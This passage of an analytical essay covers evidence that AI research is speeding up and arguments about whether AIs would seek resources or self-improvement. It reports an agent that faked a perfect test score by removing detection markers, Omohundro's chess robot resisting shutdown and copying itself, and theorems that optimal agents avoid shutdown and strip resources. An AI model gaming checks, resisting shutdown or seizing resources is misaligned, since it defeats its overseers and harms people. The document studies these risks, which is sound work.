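The September estimate relies heavily on self-reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on them less. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could see information that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own analyses. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too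 sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges from this and other evidence that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

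METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of this speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that the number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, a pace of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that this might soon change.

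Anthropic staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

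Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a real safety concern and, as he acknowledges, a commercial one.

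METR's access revealed information missing from Anthropic's own publications. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says Anthropic may already have crossed one of its own early warning thresholds.

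### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

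The index favours tasks that a program can check, the kind on which Salvaggio thought models had improved most. METR accepts that its measure could therefore overstate the real improvement.

Progress can also speed up without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can produce a burst of progress like this whether people or AI invented it. Reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation for the speedup at Anthropic, which already had them before October 2025, but the possibility of such bursts makes the 80% credited to AI harder to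 verify.

The evidence only partly rules out compute as an explanation for the gain that METR credits to AI. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and companies also use compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly the compute used to run AI researchers can grow. If Anthropic gave its AI researchers far more compute, some of the gain would also be due to that increase.

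The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Thezvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, when Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

The doubling is still plausible. METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But readers who can't see the evidence should probably give the low end of METR's range more weight than the headline suggests.

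### Does a doubled pace cross the threshold?

Anthropic keeps adding staff and compute, so feedback too weak to sustain acceleration on its own can still raise the company's pace of progress to a higher level.

The September numbers show how large that rise could be. In units of natural logarithm, a yearly tripling is 1.10, and the 4- to 5-fold yearly growth in training compute is about 1.50. Let *a* be the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of 1, it settles where it equals the growth in research effort, which is the ordinary growth in staff and chips plus the contribution from better AI:

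a = 1.10 + 0.09 × 6.5 × (a + 1.50)

The solution is about 4.8. Capability grows in proportion to *a* plus the growth in training compute, so its pace rises from 2.6 to 6.3. Feedback of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, would therefore eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast, and the pace would then level off.

If the pace had settled at exactly twice the old rate, that would imply feedback of about 8% a point. This is close to the September estimate and does not depend on asking staff how productive they feel, so it is better evidence for that estimate than the survey. It also makes it less likely that the real figure is far lower, even if the survey's fourfold result was inflated.

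The calculation has all the uncertainty of the September numbers, and it assumes that the pace has stopped rising. If the pace is still rising, the feedback is stronger than 8% and might be above the threshold. METR compared one period before October 2025 with one period after, which isn't enough to distinguish a one-time increase from the start of a continuing rise. Data from several more periods would help, especially if Anthropic published how fast its research inputs were growing. METR's assessment makes strong feedback more credible than it was in September, but it does not show that acceleration has become self-sustaining.

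### The companies' own figures

AI companies publish their own measures, which differ considerably in what they count. Anthropic's June 2026 post, *When AI builds itself*, concentrates on code. Besides the share of code that Claude writes, it reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful, since AI makes it easy to write long code.

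In the June post, Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with that of human researchers on decisions made during AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while 2025 models did so about half the time. This is more direct evidence about whether AI could run research, but picking the better next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start.

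In September, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads", meaning that Claude directs the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the work was rated by the same kind of system that did it. Thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation by the end of that year. That would require the rest of the work to be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, but companies have reason to automate the easiest work first.

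OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration*, uses a different milestone. The company says it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

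All these figures come from companies reporting on systems they sell. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The companies' figures all indicate that AI now does a large and growing share of the execution while people choose the goals, but they don't show how much faster progress would become if AI took over the rest.

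### Systems that rewrite their own code

Small experiments make the loop easier to inspect, because researchers can record every change. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper with the same title. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and tests them instead.

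It begins with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be picked, but weaker ones keep some chance.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and suggests an improvement.
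3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents improved their tools for viewing and editing files, and began trying several solutions and choosing among them. Because the agents edit their own code, these changes could also make them better at improving themselves.

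However, the weights of the underlying language model never changed. People also set the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, and the system could not change them. The system got better at using the model but had no way to make a more capable one.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims, without stopping the claims. A self-improving system gets better at whatever its test measures, so an error in the test can carry over into the next generation of agents.

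Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI that can improve only some parts of model training soon hits the same kind of bottleneck as one that can do only some research tasks. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips are already at 50% of their maximum efficiency, research can at most double their efficiency. The result is a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI also learns to improve the parts that limit progress.

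### How long could the speed-up last?

Some of the people closest to the technology expect AI to take over much more of the research soon. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on this, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, deep learning pioneers who have long warned about its dangers, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Agreement between prominent critics and senior insiders, who can see results that others can't, is evidence that the possibility is serious. It is much weaker evidence for the date, since the extrapolation assumes that recent trends continue. Clark had separately estimated a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor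 by the end of 2028.

Other forecasters were more cautious. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, gave 8%. Both forecasts came before the speed-up at Anthropic, so they may be out of date.

The more lasting objection is that algorithmic progress may depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. In the worst case described by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute is 10 and efficiency is 5, capability is 50. Raising efficiency to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it to 1,000 leaves capability at 100,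 because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Under this rule, a company with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress.

The real relationship is probably less severe. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing and they had little reason to look for others. If compute were fixed, they or their AI systems might look harder for algorithms that work well at a smaller scale.

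Data could run short too. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering training text seems to give a one-time gain, although AI may be able to produce new training tasks more or less indefinitely. Money and politics could also restrict the supply of chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

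METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic, in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence that any of them would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

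## Would an AI seek resources whatever its goal?

An AI that improves quickly might still do only what its users ask, so the classic danger argument also needs its third premise, that an AI has reason to seek improvement and resources. The usual defence of the claim about resources is instrumental convergence, since money, compute and energy help with almost any goal.

People use this defence to support three claims of very different strength:

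- Resources are useful for most goals.
- An agent with such a goal will try to get some.
- It will keep getting more without limit.

Even if resources would help an AI with almost any goal, it might not seek them, let alone give up everything else to get them. Many useful things aren't worth the trouble of getting, and most people who want more money would not give up everything else for it.

### Omohundro's chess robot

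*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a 2008 conference volume) argues that even an AI with a harmless goal needs careful design to keep it from doing harm. It predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it.

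In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't play chess without power. He predicts that it will also try to break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources.

According to the lecture, AIs will seek space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) because more of these helps with almost every goal, and an AI has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

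That sentence assumes that an AI will seek resources because they are useful. The assumption depends on Omohundro's view that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. He thought self-improvement would push AIs towards this ideal, because an AI that found a flaw such as circular preferences in itself would have reason to remove it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expected AIs to end up maximising expected utility, which means scoring every outcome, weighting the scores by probability and picking the action with the highest total. Such an agent collects resources whenever the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

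The push towards perfect consistency may be weak, though. Bostrom (2012) noted in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who could exploit them. The same is probably true of many inconsistent preferences.

### Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition

Bostrom turned Omohundro's drives into the general thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good reasons to do something without one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

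He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If both theses are right, a highly intelligent AI could care only about calculating the digits of pi and still have reason to gather computers and energy.

Bostrom also argued that some agents would acquire resources without limit. He considered the objection that people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status, so a superintelligence with no rivals to impress might seek only enough computing power to run its own mind. He replied that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything an agent might value. More computers would let it think faster and for longer, and more material would let it build backups and defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to protect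 the planet and work out how to run it better.

These benefits would shrink as the AI acquired more, but Bostrom expected the effort of acquiring more to shrink too. His example is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. Once an AI could make one, it could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe with little effort beyond building the first craft. Even a tiny benefit would then justify further expansion.

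Bostrom pointed out that an impatient agent wouldn't necessarily stop acquiring resources. If it discounts a benefit in 100 million years to nearly zero, it also discounts the cost of a spacecraft that it won't have to launch until then, so the comparison between the two stays about the same.

Bostrom limited this argument to a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals or opposition. Getting more resources may often not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to gather them or turn them into something useful, or for one that competes with others as powerful as itself. Today's AI systems are among these exceptions. They can't build self-copying spacecraft, and they run on computers owned by companies that can switch them off.

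### Why take resources from a place you don't care about?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to test the hope that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone.

The model divides the universe into separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

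An agent that is indifferent to a region may still be a danger to it, because the agent can take resources from there and spend them elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that may need some resources to start, but returns all of them and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it takes to make them.

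Their central theorem applies to an agent that is indifferent to a region. If a cheap lunch from that region would let the agent get a higher score outside it than it could get without using anything from the region, every optimal plan involves taking resources there.

A little concern for the region where people live doesn't change this. Suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without that region's resources and 130 with them, and that the best and worst possible states of the region differ by only 20 points in the agent's scoring. The agent still takes the resources, because the 30 points it gains elsewhere are more than it could lose by spoiling the region. If the states differed by 40 points, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent takes them.

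Strong concern isn't necessarily safe either, as their toy "Bit Universe" shows. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. In an example with two regions of four bits each, the agent cares only about the first, which is all 0s. Using that region alone, it can burn two bits and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the four bits in the second region instead, it can turn all four bits in the first region into 1s and score 4.

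If the agent cared about the second region too, it would still rearrange that region to suit its preferences, turning bits into 1s or burning them for use elsewhere. Anyone who liked the original pattern would be worse off whether or not the agent cared about the region.

#### What the proof assumes

The theorems follow almost directly from the set-up, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. The theorems are useful because they make the assumptions explicit. The agent must find the best plan, which in a realistic world would require near-omniscience. It is separate from its environment, so the model deals only crudely with threats to its existence or with other agents that compete for the same things. Extra resources never harm the agent, because it can always leave them unused.

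Most importantly, taking the resources has to leave the AI better off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this condition to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would ignore humanity. They reply that even if the asteroid belt is a better source of energy than Earth, an AI could use both. Each square metre of Earth's land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about another 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Anyone who concludes that an AI would leave this energy alone has to show that taking it would leave the AI worse off.

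Their reply to writers who expect AIs to trade and cooperate is similar. The agent in the model trades only while trade brings in more than force would. Bostrom saw the same danger in relying on an AI's self-interest to keep it well behaved, because its behaviour could change suddenly once it no longer gained from cooperating.

These replies are convincing for an AI far stronger than everyone else combined. If a weaker one took things by force, it would probably provoke a response, such as losing its access or being shut down, and the theorem doesn't determine how much it would lose as a result. A commenter on the forum post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* asked how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model and how relevant the model is to reality, but expected the pattern to hold in many other toy models.

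### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a given goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues instead fix the environment and ask what share of all possible goals would make a given action best.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action affects which state comes next. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

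Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure the power of a state, they take a large range of reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from that state under each one, and average the results:

power of state s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

R(s) is the reward for being in the state, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward for the state it is already in. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones, and the fraction in front converts the total into something like a reward per step.

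Suppose rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can move to either of two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

#### A choice between two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A. The right door leads to a room where the agent can pick either B or C. All three outcomes are permanent, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, so all three are equally likely to be the best.

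There are six equally likely ways to rank the outcomes, if ties are too rare to matter:

| Ranking, best first | Best door |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Left |
| A, C, B | Left |
| B, A, C | Right |
| B, C, A | Right |
| C, A, B | Right |
| C, B, A | Right |

The right door is best two times in three. If it led to nine outcomes instead of two, there would be ten outcomes in all, each with the same chance of being best, and the right door would be best nine times in ten. (These odds happen to equal the average rewards of 2/3 and 9/10 for rewards between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. If rewards ran from 0 to 100, the averages would be 100 times larger and the odds would be the same.)

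The agent in this example goes right because the thing it wants is more likely to be there, not because it values options for their own sake.

#### The symmetry argument

The theorem doesn't rely on random rewards. If a reward function favours the left door, say with 10 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, swapping the rewards of A and B gives one that favours the right door. This swap pairs each reward function that favours the left with a different one that favours the right. Among all the ways to assign the same numbers to the outcomes, those that favour the left can therefore never outnumber those that favour the right. In this example, two assignments favour the left and four favour the right, because the 10 can go to either B or C.

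Turner and colleagues extend this to much more complicated environments. Their main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. If one group of possible long-run outcomes contains a copy of another group, and certain technical conditions hold, then for most reward functions the larger group is at least as good to end up in. "Most" means at least half of the ways of reassigning the rewards, leaving out ties.

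Shutdown is the most important application. In many of these models, a switched-off system stays in one final state while a running system can reach many others, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state, but staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

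Resources fit this pattern less neatly, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate them. Someone with £100 can do everything that someone with £10 can, by leaving £90 in the bank. But getting the other £90 takes time and may close off other possibilities, so the person who gets it may no longer be able to do everything they could have done with £10.

### From a theorem to a prediction

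Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real systems usually observe only part of their environment, and training rarely produces an optimal policy.

They illustrate this with a version of the lottery. Some sequence of choices would lead a person to buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. In their example, one path offers more outcomes than another, but nearly all the actions along it lead to the same outcome, and the agent has almost no chance of finding the few that lead elsewhere. The path with fewer outcomes gives that agent more practical power. An AI that can't use a large budget has less reason to seek one.

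Even a perfect planner may not seek more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going north leads to a junction with three possible outcomes, and going north-east leads directly to two of those three. The northern junction gives the agent more power, with an average best reward of 3/4 compared with 2/3 to the north-east. Yet going north-east is better two times in three, because going north is a detour unless the agent wants the third outcome.

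Costs can also reverse the result. Go back to the two doors, with rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose that going right costs the agent 0.2, perhaps in time or in the risk of getting caught:

| Outcomes behind the right door | Chance that right is best, no cost | Chance that right is best, cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% |

If the right door leads to only two outcomes, a modest penalty for choosing it is enough to make the left door the better bet. A great many outcomes can outweigh the penalty for most goals, but about a fifth of goals would still favour the left door however many outcomes the right one led to. Whether an AI has reason to seek resources therefore depends on how much they would expand its options and how hard they are to get.

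#### Goals are not random draws

Counting possible goals also doesn't predict which goals AIs will have, because the count treats a reward function that somebody might deliberately choose as no more likely than a scrambled version of it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. For example, a company might reward an AI for finishing a task and then stopping, an outcome that a random reward function would seldom favour. An AI trained on a reward may not end up pursuing that reward, which makes its goals even harder to predict.

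The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts the conclusion even if goals are random. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to study Sia, an imaginary agent with randomly chosen desires. He concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival, her intelligence, new technology or the acquisition of resources. But he finds that she would tend to preserve her desires and to favour choices that leave her more choices later.

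The disagreement is easiest to see in a one-off decision. If Sia's desires are random, she is as likely to want a world where she ends up poor as one where she ends up rich, so nothing favours getting rich. One reply is that a one-off decision can't test the claim, because resources are supposed to help an agent by being available to use later. When Gallow includes later choices, he finds a bias towards keeping options open, which is close to what Turner and colleagues prove. The remaining disagreement is about whether gathering resources amounts to keeping options open. It does in many practical cases, but an AI that spends a year raising money gives up whatever else it could have done in that year, and we can't tell from a general theorem whether the money matters more than what it gave up.

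In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad, a philosopher who also doubts the intelligence explosion, criticises the whole family of theorems, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. He describes the idea behind them as having two parts: many kinds of agents would find power helpful for their goals, and hence they would pursue it. The step from the first part to the second is the weakest part of the argument. An accountant would find her company's money useful for almost any goal, but most accountants don't steal it, because they might get caught and may also think stealing is wrong.

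The word "power" can also mislead. In the theorems, an agent seeks power if it keeps more outcomes within reach, which might only mean staying switched on or not breaking a vase. Fears about AI concern systems that take power away from people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why the first kind of power-seeking leads to the second.

#### What the theorems' defenders can say

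Several of these objections weaken as AI gets more capable. Developers are trying to bring trained systems closer to optimal, and a better planner is more likely to notice that extra resources would help and to find a way to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that although no real system can find the best plan every time, one that roughly maximises a goal would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. This suggests that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one, though it doesn't show when an AI would be capable enough to do this.

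AI systems' goals aren't random, which can make them either more or less likely to seek resources. Many random goals would need no resources at all, but companies build AI to run businesses, write software and cure diseases, and money and compute help a lot with goals like these. An AI told to cure cancer might have much more use for laboratories than one with a random goal. Designers can try to add rules against an AI taking what doesn't belong to it, but Turner and colleagues warn that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

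Defenders can also reply that the danger doesn't depend on most AIs behaving badly. If one system in a hundred had a strong tendency to take resources and a company ran a million copies of it, it would be dangerous even if the other ninety-nine were harmless. But this reply replaces the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek resources with the weaker claim that some particular goal might.

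### How much would an AI take?

The claim that resources are useful for most goals holds up well. It has exceptions, such as an AI that wants to own nothing or one that already has all it can use, but even the critics mostly dispute what follows from it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the broader claim that power helps with a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for predicting what an AI will do. That seems right, because in Turner and colleagues' framework the amount of power a state gives depends on which goals are included in the average. It can therefore be hard to say which of two actions would gain more power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

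An AI can be expected to seek some resources only if several conditions hold. It must pursue a goal over time, and more resources must help with that goal. It must also see a way to get them, expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and have no other goal or rule that stops it. A chatbot answering a question about grammar meets few of these conditions. An agent with a month-long project, limited compute and a company credit card might meet all of them. How often real systems meet them all can't be derived from the theorems and has to be studied through experiments and incident reports.

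The arguments give the least support to unlimited acquisition. Turner and colleagues' theorem compares larger sets of options with smaller ones, but it doesn't show how far an agent would go to enlarge them. Their measure of power suggests a reason to stop, because each new option adds less than the one before. With rewards between 0 and 1, a choice among n outcomes gives an average best reward of n/(n + 1). Going from one outcome to two adds about 0.17, but going from nine to ten adds only about 0.009.

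Suppose an agent must buy options before it knows which outcome it will want. If each option costs 0.01, the agent should stop at nine. If the cost falls to 0.0001, it should stop at 99. It should keep collecting options forever only if they are free. Falling costs therefore matter greatly to Bostrom's argument. He thought that even an AI told to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count repeatedly, but only if doing so had no relevant cost.

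An AI could be dangerous without wanting every available resource. Even an amount that is trivial to a superintelligence might include a power grid that a city needs. An AI that wanted only a little more time to finish its work could also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

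## Would an AI want to improve itself?

Most lists of convergent instrumental goals include self-improvement alongside resource acquisition, because a more capable agent is better at achieving almost anything. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," according to *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence.

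Bostrom expected many agents to want better reasoning, but thought some would not. An agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and becoming smarter may take more time or computing power than it is worth. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain. But an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would value improvement very highly.

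A more basic problem is that the improved system might have different goals. An AI that wants to protect forests would have no reason to build a more capable successor that wants to clear them. Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. He considered this more fundamental than survival for software, since a program loses little if an exact copy replaces it.

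Omohundro saw the same danger. He still expected an AI to change its own code, but only after studying itself closely and making its goals explicit, because a subtle mistake could spoil its whole future. He thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless, since the AI would look for a way around any barrier. For example, if its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the improved version.

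### Salib's case for restraint

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he accepts the standard argument that a highly capable, misaligned AI would threaten people, and argues that it would threaten other AIs too. An AI that builds a more capable system can't be sure what that system will want, any more than people can. He writes of AIs having fears and reasons, but his argument only requires them to act as if they did.

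An AI could fail to pass on its goal even if it copied the goal into its successor. One of Salib's two reasons is that the goal may refer to the AI itself. Training usually rewards a system for what it does, so an AI trained to make paperclips may come to value only the paperclips that it makes. A copy would value only its own, and the two would compete for steel.

The other reason is that an AI may not have learned the goal that its training rewarded, a problem known as *goal misgeneralisation*. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys, so every key the AI collected let it open another chest. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were now useless.

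An AI trained to make paperclips might learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would regard it as a failure. The original couldn't easily pass on its real goal either, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret fully. Salib thinks the problem is much the same whether an AI trains a separate successor or retrains itself.

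### Which ability comes first?

An AI that has a reason to avoid self-improvement might not realise that it does. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's first danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
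| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the order *see risk, improve, align* is by far the most likely. In this case, the AI understands early on that a more capable system might have other goals. Later it learns enough about machine learning to build one, but it holds back because it can't control what the new system would want. It has to solve alignment with only its existing abilities, which could take a long time. If people solve their own alignment problem in the meantime, they can align the AI with human goals before it becomes much more capable.

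If the order is *improve, see risk, align*, the AI improves itself for some rounds before it notices the danger, then stops at the level it has reached. If the order is *improve, align, see risk*, it never stops, because it already knows how to avoid the danger when it notices it.

Salib expects AI systems to gain the easier abilities first: recognising the risk, then advancing AI research, then solving alignment. Most people can understand why a hostile machine would be dangerous, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that deliberate self-improvement requires everything needed to recognise the risk, plus advanced technical knowledge.

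That ranking doesn't cover improvement by trial and error. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrote its own code without needing to understand the risk. Salib sets aside tools that people use to improve AI but that have no awareness of their own goals, because he is answering the classic argument about rational agents, though he calls these tools a serious danger.

His treatment of alignment is also too optimistic. He says that if alignment were easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon, which would be excellent news. However, an AI only has to align its successor with its own goals, which might be easier than aligning it with human values, especially if the AI's goals are simple or it understands its own workings better than people do. It could then improve itself safely from its own point of view while people still had no way to make it safe for them. For the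 same reason, his low rating for *see risk, align, improve* seems too generous. That AI would know how to align a successor by the time it could build one, so it would have no reason to wait any longer.

### Could AIs resist together?

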